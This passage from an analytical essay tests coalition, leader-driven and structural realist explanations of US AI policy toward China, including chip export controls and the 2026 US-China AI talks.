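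In both cases domestic politics prevailed over a policy that officials could have defended as a way to compete with China. This favours the coalition explanation over a pure balance-of-power account. Rivalry seems to have protected only policies that Trump's supporters could accept.

Coalitions do not explain everything either. Most Republicans told Gallup they wanted safety rules even if AI development slowed, yet Trump removed much of Biden's safety policy. Voters probably cared too little about AI for these opinions to affect him, and industry and his own advisers may have influenced him more. Trump's own preferences could also explain which policies lasted, since he kept those he liked and dropped the others.

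Myrick's earlier paper, *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), gives another reason to doubt that Chinese power alone produced agreement. It found that foreign threats had limited ability to reduce partisan division in the United States, and that responses to threats depended on the domestic politics of the time. One of its studies was an experiment that made a threat from China seem more serious.

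Both parties also regarded Iran as an adversary, but Obama's nuclear agreement became a partisan issue before the 2016 election, and Trump later withdrew from it. A foreign danger can therefore exist for years without producing a stable policy. A structural account of the China case also has to explain why politicians in both parties came to interpret this danger in similar ways. The size of China's economy and its importance to American technology companies are plausible reasons, and both are lasting conditions.

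### The talks of 2026

The 2026 AI talks with China test the argument in the opposite direction, because Washington moved some way toward shared-threat framing under the same president and party. Lasting conditions alone cannot explain this change in how officials presented AI, since those conditions were the same before and after it.

Trump's relationship with Xi is one possible cause. Ng reported that Trump praised their "very special relationship" in Shenzhen, and Trump has often preferred direct deals between leaders. This favours a leader-driven explanation. But his view of guardrails softened between September and November while his personality stayed the same, so that explanation also has to include advisers such as Bessent, trade negotiations, and events such as the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model.

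The talks give little support to an explanation based on party, since presidents of both parties opened them. Progress also came later in both Biden's term and Trump's first. Chivvis and Hsia report that Biden's diplomacy with China foundered in his first two years, then improved as officials restored high-level contacts and prepared for his 2023 summit with Xi. Trump's first-term trade war led to a limited trade agreement near the end of the term, before the pandemic ruined relations again.

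The three presidencies, two of them Trump's, suggest that presidents who begin by confronting China later come under pressure to stabilize the relationship, perhaps because the harms and dangers of confrontation become clearer. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but if this pressure recurs whoever is in office, it would itself be a structural cause pushing toward talks.

A defender of the structural explanation can build on this. Waltz claimed that a state's position makes some actions more likely than others, not that it dictates every policy. Jervis points out that realism "neither urges belligerent policies nor expects them", and that realists have long valued diplomacy as a way to limit the harm from conflict. Two rivals that could both suffer from an AI accident have good reason to talk even if they don't trust each other. The dispute over chips also continued during the talks.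 Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, reported that chip curbs and a scandal over Nvidia followed Trump to Shenzhen.

Waltz's later work supports the same reply. In a 2000 essay, he argued that even large changes in communication and warfare happen within the international system without changing it. On this view, dangerous AI models can give rivals new subjects to discuss, but the talks would be a new way of managing a competition whose causes had not changed.

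This is a good reply, and it fits the limited commitments the two governments made. It fits defensive realism better than offensive realism, because a state determined to maximize its power would have less reason to warn its rival about accidents.

The reply also makes the structural explanation less informative. If structural causes make a chip ban and a friendly summit similarly likely, then neither event provides much evidence for them. To make the explanation more informative, its proponents have to specify which outcomes it makes unlikely.

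A structural explanation could predict, for example, that no president will accept parity with China or give up advanced chip controls while China remains a close competitor. That prediction has barely held so far. Trump has kept the aim of American leadership and still withholds Nvidia's best chips, but he approved sales of the H200. A future president who had no part in making these policies would provide a better test than Trump can, especially if no new Chinese breakthrough came the week that president took office.
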